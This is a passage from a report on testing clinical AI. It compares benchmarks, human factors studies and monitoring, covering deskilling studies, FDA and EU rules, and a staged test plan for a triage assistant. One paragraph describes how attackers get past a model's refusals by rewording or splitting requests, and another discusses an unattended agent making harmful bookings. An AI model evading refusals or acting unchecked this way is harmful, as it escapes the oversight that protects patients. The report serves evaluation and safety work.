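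A benchmark of simulated crossings could have revealed the fault in the software if it had included a person crossing away from a crosswalk, but it would have revealed nothing about the operator. A short test with an observer in the car would probably have missed the operator's phone use too, because few people would look at a phone while an examiner watched. The takeover experiments with drivers mostly measure how people respond to an alarm, not whether they keep watching the road for weeks without one. Checking video from ordinary shifts would have been a better test of the operator's attention.

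### Does using AI make people lose their skill?

Some effects take months to appear. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark polyps. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

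The drop was similar after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study was not randomised and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could significantly affect detection, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

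Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without it. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection rates after AI was introduced, both with and without it.

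A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
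| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish effect may be real but temporary. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish fall. Among the inexperienced doctors, normal learning could have hidden a loss, since the first and last phases were on average about 17 months apart.

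The evidence for loss of skill is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in only one clinical study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran that study, called it "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to critics.

Some critics question whether the loss would matter. Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, argues that "confiscation studies", which take a tool away and measure the decline, test a situation that rarely occurs outside the laboratory. Nobody judges carpenters by how well they work without a hammer, and Nielsen would rather measure how well people direct and correct an AI. This argument is persuasive for skills that people no longer need. But a hospital can lose its AI in a cyberattack or a power cut, and a doctor who can no longer spot a polyp unaided can't notice when the AI misses one.

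van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, take a position between these two. They expect doctors to shift their attention to other parts of the job, which they consider safe if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. A hospital with such records could detect a decline, but it would still need a group that had never used the AI to find the cause.

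### The limits of human factors testing

Tests with people have weaknesses of their own, even when they are well designed:

- **Rare events.** If 15 nurses each triage eight patients, they see 120 cases. A problem that arises once in 1,000 cases has only an 11% chance of appearing. Testers can stage it, but only if they have already thought of it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that nobody can collect real data on situations that have yet to occur.
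- **Awareness of being observed.** A nurse with an observer in the room may read every explanation and answer every alert. The test then shows what nurses can do, which is useful for judging a screen but may overstate how carefully they work on a normal night.
- **Unrepresentative participants.** People who volunteer for a study of AI may like it more than their colleagues do. Small groups also make averages fragile. Between the first and last phases of the Norwegian trial, detection fell for six doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.
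- **Cost.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, a trial needs about 1,370 patients in each of the groups it compares. To detect a rise from 30% to 31%, it needs about 33,000. The Norwegian trial had between 476 and 1,088 colonoscopies per phase at each level of experience.
- **Models replaced before the results appear.** The Norwegian trial began in November 2021 and its results appeared in June 2026. Developers may update a model many times in that period, and the National Academies committee says that testers must evaluate each retrained version again.

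The last problem affects some findings more than others. An update to a model can make its measured error rate obsolete. But a finding about people, such as that they stop answering alerts that are usually false, will probably hold for the next model if its alerts are just as unreliable. The reversal errors pilots made in the 1940s are still a useful warning to display designers.

### Agents that act without a user

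When an AI agent sorts referral letters and books appointments overnight, no user is present to make a use error, so the hospital needs a benchmark to measure how often the agent books the wrong clinic. Even if the agent handles 300 test letters without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would mean about 20 mistakes in a night with 2,000 letters.

Human factors testing can still cover the people who set up, supervise and depend on the agent. A manager has to write instructions that convey what they intend, and a clerk has to understand the morning's report. Testers could give ten clerks a report in which the agent has booked three patients into the wrong clinic, and measure how many clerks notice, how long they take and whether they can undo the bookings. They could also ask someone to stop the agent halfway through a job. But such a test won't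 catch a mistake that leaves no trace in the report, or one that nobody can reverse by the time the clerk reads it.

### Deliberate misuse

Participants in a human factors test are usually trying to do the job properly, so the test reveals little about people who want to cause harm. It can reveal shortcuts that people take without meaning any harm. For example, nurses short of time might copy the previous patient's vital signs to get past a required field. The actors playing patients follow a script, so the test is less likely to reveal that real patients have learned to say "chest pain" to get the assistant to move them up the queue.

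A benchmark can include harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. But the requests are fixed, while a real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or try again later. Red-teamers imitate real attackers more closely because they adapt when they fail. But a successful attack doesn't show how much harm it would enable. To estimate that, researchers need a human uplift study that substitutes a harmless task for the dangerous one.

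### Hazards and tests

The table compares a well-made benchmark, a single session with representative users, and monitoring after release, which includes logs, observation and checks of results.

| Hazard | Capability benchmark | Single session with users | Monitoring in real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers in common cases | Reveals: it can cover thousands of cases with known answers | Hints: each person sees only a few cases | Reveals, if someone checks the final outcomes |
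| Wrong answers in rare cases | Reveals, if its authors include them | Misses, unless testers stage them | Hints: the first sign may be an injured patient |
| Poor input, such as dark photographs or missing symptoms | Hints: the number of excluded cases is a warning | Reveals, if the test copies the real surroundings | Reveals: staff and logs show what goes wrong |
| A confusing screen | Misses: nobody uses the screen | Reveals: observers see errors and close calls | Hints: many errors go unreported |
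| People follow wrong advice | Misses: it scores only the advice | Reveals, with seeded errors, though people may be unusually alert | Hints: someone must check the accepted advice |
| Too many false alerts | Reveals, once combined with the real prevalence | Misses: testers usually include too many true cases | Reveals: logs count them |
| People stop answering alerts | Hints: a low share of true alerts is a warning | Misses: it is too short, and people know they are being observed | Reveals: logs show the response rate |
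| Loss of skill | Misses: it tests only the model | Misses: the change takes months | Hints: the cause is unclear without a comparison group |
| A fault introduced by an update | Reveals: testers can rerun the same cases | Misses, unless they repeat the session | Hints: a small change is hard to notice |
| A harmful action by an unattended agent | Reveals, if the tasks and tools are realistic | Hints: it shows whether people can notice and stop the agent | Reveals, but perhaps too late |
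| Deliberate misuse | Hints: its requests are fixed, but attackers adapt | Misses: participants are trying to do the job properly | Hints: it finds only the misuse that someone detects |

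## How can the two be combined, and what do regulators ask for?

A developer who wants to cover all these hazards has to run several kinds of test and decide which to repeat when the model changes. Regulators settle part of this by asking for evidence about both a system's accuracy and its users, but they say less about how a change in the accuracy evidence should affect the evidence about users.

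### How the FDA divides the evidence

The most detailed American advice is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that meets the law.

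The FDA splits validation into two parts. Performance validation shows that a device works reliably in the patients it is meant for, and human factors validation shows whether the intended users can reach their goals with it safely. Performance validation can involve people too. The FDA may mainly want to know whether the output was right if a device works largely by itself, but if the device advises someone, the FDA may focus on whether that person does at least as well with it as without it. For software that helps doctors read scans, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors read images with and without the AI. By the same reasoning, the developer of the triage assistant would need to compare nurses' performance with and without it, and couldn't rely on the score of 95%.

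Appendix C of the draft covers performance tests. The FDA wants manufacturers to fix the analysis plan in advance, keep the test data away from the people who build the model, and allow for repeated measurements of the same patient when they calculate margins of error. It also warns about software that rejects poor images. In its example, two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but app A rejects more photographs than app B. App A may look more accurate only because it has rejected the hard cases.

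Suppose model A rejects 15% of photographs and is right on 97% of the rest, while model B rejects 5% and is right on 94% of the rest. The FDA suggests checking the worst case, in which every rejected photograph counts as an error. A's accuracy is then 82.5% (0.85 × 0.97) and B's is 89.3% (0.95 × 0.94).

Appendix D covers devices that have no critical tasks, whose makers may not need to submit a human factors validation report. These makers may still want to show that users can find, understand and apply the device's information. The FDA expects this to be harder when users have little training in interpreting a model's output, when they have to act urgently, and when updates change the model. A triage nurse could face all three. The agency suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. A seeded-error test would provide much of that evidence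 for cases where the output is wrong.

The FDA also describes plans for monitoring a device after release, including for changes in users' behaviour. But it generally doesn't require such a plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which is for products similar to ones already on sale.

### Four questions and three categories

A second document tells manufacturers how much human factors evidence to send. The FDA began work on it in 2016 with a draft list of high-priority devices, later replaced the list with a method based on risk, and published the final version on 29 May 2026, according to the notice for the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026). It has applied since 1 August 2026. Manufacturers answer up to four questions:

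| Decision point | Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Is this a change to a device the FDA has authorised, or a new device with much the same interface as one of the maker's own? | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Does anything change in the interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labelling? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? | Go to D | Category 2 |
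| D | Given the interface's history and complexity and the existing safeguards, should the FDA see new validation data? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

In category 1, the manufacturer sends a conclusion and a short summary. In category 2, it adds a description of the users, the interface and known problems, and explains why it isn't sending validation test results. In category 3, it sends a full report with a use-related risk analysis and the results of a validation test.

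Fiala and Maiorana give two examples of category 2. One is an implanted infusion pump with a larger reservoir. Its labelling changes, but doctors program it exactly as before, so the change affects no critical task. The other is a new lancet for drawing a drop of blood. It has critical tasks, but it is simple and works like lancets that have been on sale for years. The triage assistant would almost certainly fall into category 3 because it is new, nearly every step is a critical task, and it has no long record of safe use.

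The categories determine only what a manufacturer submits to the FDA. Fiala said that a category 1 device is subject to the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in category 3. Manufacturers follow their own procedures to decide when to run a validation test, and the FDA recommends that they keep the results even if they don't submit them.

### Europe and the US military

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets requirements for both the accuracy and the human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers to state that level in the instructions. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

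A provider can meet much of Article 15 with benchmark results. Compliance with Article 14 is harder to check because the article describes what people must be able to do. A provider could put a warning about automation bias in the manual, but only a test with users would show whether the warning has any effect. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of participants or a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

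These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Department of Defense instruction *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (2022) tells managers of weapons and equipment programmes to plan for human factors together with staffing, training and safety. The department's AI office has divided testing into four kinds: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, people working with it, and the whole system in operation. This list is useful for hospitals too, because the second kind is easy to forget. A triage model built for temperatures in Celsius might work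 well by itself but give wrong results when the hospital's records supply them in Fahrenheit.

### A better algorithm behind the same screen

The FDA's example of improved software for spotting gut lesions shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of evidence. Because the screen, users, training and labelling stay the same, the manufacturer answers no at decision point B, which puts the submission in category 1. Fiala and Maiorana's sample text needs only two paragraphs to explain why the submission contains no new human factors data.

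Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that such an update can make a team worse, because people have learned when the old version tended to be wrong. The nurses in the earlier example had this problem when they went on checking children's cases after an update had moved the triage assistant's mistakes to elderly patients. Suppose they correct 80% of its mistakes with children but only 20% of its mistakes with everyone else:

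| Per 1,000 patients | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes with children | 40 | 10 |
| Mistakes with other patients | 10 | 30 |
| All mistakes | 50 | 40 |
| Mistakes that nurses correct | 34 | 14 |
| Mistakes that affect patients | 16 | 26 |

The assistant's accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, and 10 more patients per 1,000 get the wrong level.

There is still a good case for the FDA's approach. The manufacturer has to send evidence of how the new algorithm performs, which could include a reader study. If every improvement also required a new validation test, some patients would wait longer for a better product. The test might not detect the problem either, because fifteen participants are too few to measure a modest change in reliance, and newly recruited ones have no habits from the old version. The effect also depends on users knowing where the AI fails, since a doctor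 who never finds out which lesions the software missed can't have learned to look for them.

The argument against it is that decision point B doesn't cover the advice itself. A manufacturer that answers no at B never reaches decision point C, where it would have to consider whether the update affects a critical task, such as noticing a lesion the software hasn't marked.

A benchmark could help decide which updates need a test with users. Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The earlier update that fixed 30 of the triage assistant's 50 mistakes and made 20 new ones has a compatibility of 930 / 950, or 97.9%. On three prediction tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalising new mistakes during training, which may reduce accuracy.

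The FDA could reasonably ask manufacturers for this figure and a list of the new mistakes, grouped by type of patient. This would take almost no extra work, since manufacturers already have both sets of answers. If the new mistakes were few and scattered, two paragraphs would be enough. If they were concentrated in one group of patients, the manufacturer should run a seeded-error test with people who have used the old version for months.

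Manufacturers can also agree on future updates with regulators in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the performance the device must keep. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must remain safe and effective. A plan for the triage assistant could allow retraining every three months as long as the assistant's score doesn't fall for any age group, and require a seeded-error test if compatibility drops below 98%.

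### A staged programme for the triage assistant

The developer of the triage assistant could run the inexpensive tests first and leave those that expose patients to the assistant until last. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real developer would agree on thresholds with hospitals before testing.

| Stage | Result that stops the programme | Change that reopens the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
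| 1. Benchmark | More than 3 of 300 heart attacks rated as able to wait, or a clearly lower score for one group of patients | Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
| 2. Simulated users | Any dangerous recommendation after a plausible message | A change in how the assistant asks questions or words its answers |
| 3. Formative tests | A use error on a critical task, until a redesign removes its cause | A new screen, or a new kind of output such as written reasons |
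| 4. Validation test with seeded errors | A serious use error caused by the design, or a catch rate too low for nurses to do better than they do unaided | New users, or mistakes that move to other patients or become harder to spot |
| 5. Silent running | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients too low to help its nurses | A new underlying model or a new records system |
| 6. Randomised trial | More emergencies rated too low with the assistant than without it | A new role, such as deciding alone, or results in stages 4 and 5 clearly worse than before the trial |
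| 7. Monitoring | A sustained rise in wrong recommendations that nurses accept | None, because this stage never closes |

Three failures in 300 on the benchmark would look like a failure rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%, so the developer shouldn't relax the limit further. The developer should also save every mistake to use in the validation test.

In the simulated-user stage, language models playing nurses can send the assistant thousands of incomplete or misspelled notes. Simulated users are a poor guide to how real people behave, so failure at this stage can stop the programme, but passing can't count in the assistant's favour.

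The formative and validation tests follow the steps described earlier, except that the validation test also includes seeded errors. The developer should report the share of seeded errors that nurses catch and, separately, the use errors that the screen causes. A clearer display is needed if a nurse misreads level 2 as level 4, but the assistant itself may need to be improved if it wrongly gives level 4 and the nurse reads that correctly and believes it.

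During silent running, the assistant receives live data from the triage desk, but nobody there sees its output. Researchers later compare its recommendations with the patients' diagnoses. This reveals missing data, unusual patients and the true number of false alarms without influencing any nurse.

Rare conditions take a long time to assess in this way. In a department with 150 arrivals a day, four weeks of silent running would cover 4,200 patients. If 1% had heart attacks, there would be 42 of them. If the assistant missed two, its true miss rate could be from about 1% to 16%. The developer also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent assistant recognises a heart attack that the nurse has missed. A doctor who isn't working at the desk could review such cases within minutes, though each intervention would let the assistant affect care, which silent running is meant to avoid.

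Silent running can start before the validation test, once the assistant has passed the benchmark. The mistakes the assistant makes with real patients work well as seeded errors in that test.

By this point, the developer can predict the result of the trial. Suppose nurses in the validation test decided correctly 97% of the time when the advice was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong. With the benchmark accuracy of 95%, the formula for team accuracy gives

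0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.939

If the assistant's accuracy falls to 92% during silent running, the prediction falls too:

0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.35 = 0.920

If nurses get 88% right without the assistant, a trial still looks worthwhile. If nurses in the trial then get 89% right instead of the expected 92%, and the difference is too large to be chance, the developer knows that nurses on a real shift are using the assistant differently from those in the validation test. The developer needs both the benchmark and the trial to learn this.

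The hospital could run a randomised trial, assigning each shift to work with or without the assistant. It should keep the same version of the model throughout, and an independent committee should check the results for signs of harm while the trial is running.

Each month, a doctor could monitor the system by reviewing 100 recommendations that nurses accepted. If 3% are normally wrong, the sample will contain three mistakes on average, and seven or more about one month in thirty by chance alone, so seven would be a sensible alarm level. But if the true rate doubled to 6%, the sample would contain seven or more mistakes in only about 40% of months, and the hospital would typically need two or three months to notice. A larger sample would shorten the delay.

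If the assistant runs on another company's model, that company may change the model without warning. The FDA has asked for advice on how manufacturers should detect such changes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) proposes running the same test every night. This takes few resources and would catch a sudden drop in the score, provided the developer first measures how much the score varies from night to night when nothing has changed.

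### How many nurses does it take?

Stage 4 needs more than the usual 15 nurses per group if it is to measure reliance. Suppose the developer wants to know whether showing the symptoms behind each recommendation raises the share of wrong recommendations that nurses catch from p₁ = 30% to p₂ = 50%. One group sees the symptoms and the other doesn't. Call each occasion when a nurse faces a wrong recommendation an error trial. The number of independent error trials needed in each group is about

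n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference of this size. The result is

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90

To tell 30% from 40%, the developer would need about 350.

These figures assume that every error trial is independent, which is true only if each nurse faces one wrong recommendation. A sceptical nurse will catch most of the mistakes and a trusting one will miss most of them, so a second error trial with the same nurse adds less information than one with someone new. If each nurse faces m wrong recommendations, the developer has to multiply n by

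1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one nurse's responses are. At 0, they are no more alike than those of different nurses, and at 1 they are always the same. With ρ = 0.2, the figures are:

| Wrong recommendations per nurse | Error trials per group | Nurses per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 126 | 42 |
| 5 | 162 | 33 |
| 10 | 252 | 26 |

Increasing the number of wrong recommendations each nurse sees from one to five means the study needs 57 fewer nurses per group, while going from five to ten reduces the number by only seven more. Adding wrong recommendations also makes the test less realistic. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, a nurse would have to triage 100 patients to see five mistakes, which takes almost seven hours at four minutes each. The developer can shorten the session by raising the error rate, but then nurses will probably be more alert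 than usual.

If every nurse faces the same five mistakes, the developer learns little about any others. The developer would do better to collect 50 or more real mistakes and give each nurse a random selection.

The randomised trial needs far more people because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose nurses now rate 10% of emergencies too low, and the developer hopes to reduce this to 7%. The same formula gives about 1,350 emergencies per group. If 5% of arrivals are emergencies, that means 27,000 patients per group, or 54,000 in all. A department with 150 arrivals a day would need about a year, or longer if patients on the same shift tend to get similar care. Few developers will leave a model unchanged for that long, so it makes more sense to run the trial at ten hospitals at once.

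### Proposals for joining the methods

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests its own sequence for generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The sequence is modeled on how doctors qualify, through exams, supervised practice and later reassessment. A device would first go through benchmarking and then "clinical confirmation", with more evidence required the more independently it acts and the more harm a wrong output could do.

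Innolitics lists ten abilities that the benchmarks would cover, among them recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and asking follow-up questions. Testers would examine the finished product, not the underlying model alone. Clinical confirmation could take five forms:

- running the device on past patients' data
- silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
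- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

This is close to the staged programme, but it involves users less. One of the ten abilities, communication, includes automation bias, which a benchmark can measure only indirectly because it occurs in people. Of the five forms of confirmation, only a prospective study would normally show what the intended users do with the output. Actors who know which symptoms they should have may report them more clearly than patients would, and incomplete reports were a large part of the problem in the Oxford study. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises the more basic objection that the paper discusses how to test devices whose output varies, but not how manufacturers should set the requirements the tests are supposed to check.

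The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised, argues that a study before release tests one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. Lenz points out that the FDA has made similar offers before and has been reluctant to act on them.

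The trade is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and come to light quickly. It is much riskier for triage, where a hospital might take months to notice a rise in accepted mistakes, as in the monitoring example above. The FDA also asks who should do the monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The answer matters because a manufacturer can rerun a benchmark by itself but usually needs the hospital's help to find out what happened to patients. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

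Two other proposals from 2026 deal with parts of the sequence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers the trial stage, which gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect. A trial can show that the assistant, rather than a quieter month, caused the difference in results. But its findings apply only to the combination of model, users and tasks it tested, so even under these guidelines, each update still needs quicker tests.

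Choong and colleagues start at the other end, with the choice of tasks. If evaluators study real uses first, as human-centred design requires, they can turn what they find into scenarios for every later test. Suppose the developer has watched nurses start typing before patients finish talking. It could write 200 scenarios in which the most important symptom comes last, and use them in three ways:

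| Test | Correct levels |
| --- | --- |
| Assistant alone, with the full description | 95% |
| Assistant alone, with only what nurses typed | 80% |
| Nurses using the assistant, with actors as patients | 86% |

In this invented example, missing information lowers the assistant's score by 15 points, and the nurses' judgement recovers six of them. The developer can see that it should first work on getting the last symptom into the record, perhaps by having the assistant ask a question before it recommends a level. If the benchmark and the user test had used different tasks, the developer couldn't tell whether the difference came from the nurses or from harder cases.

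Once dozens of nurses have seen a shared scenario, it can end up in a training course or on the internet, and then in a model's training data. The developer would need to keep some scenarios secret for the benchmark and replace the others regularly.
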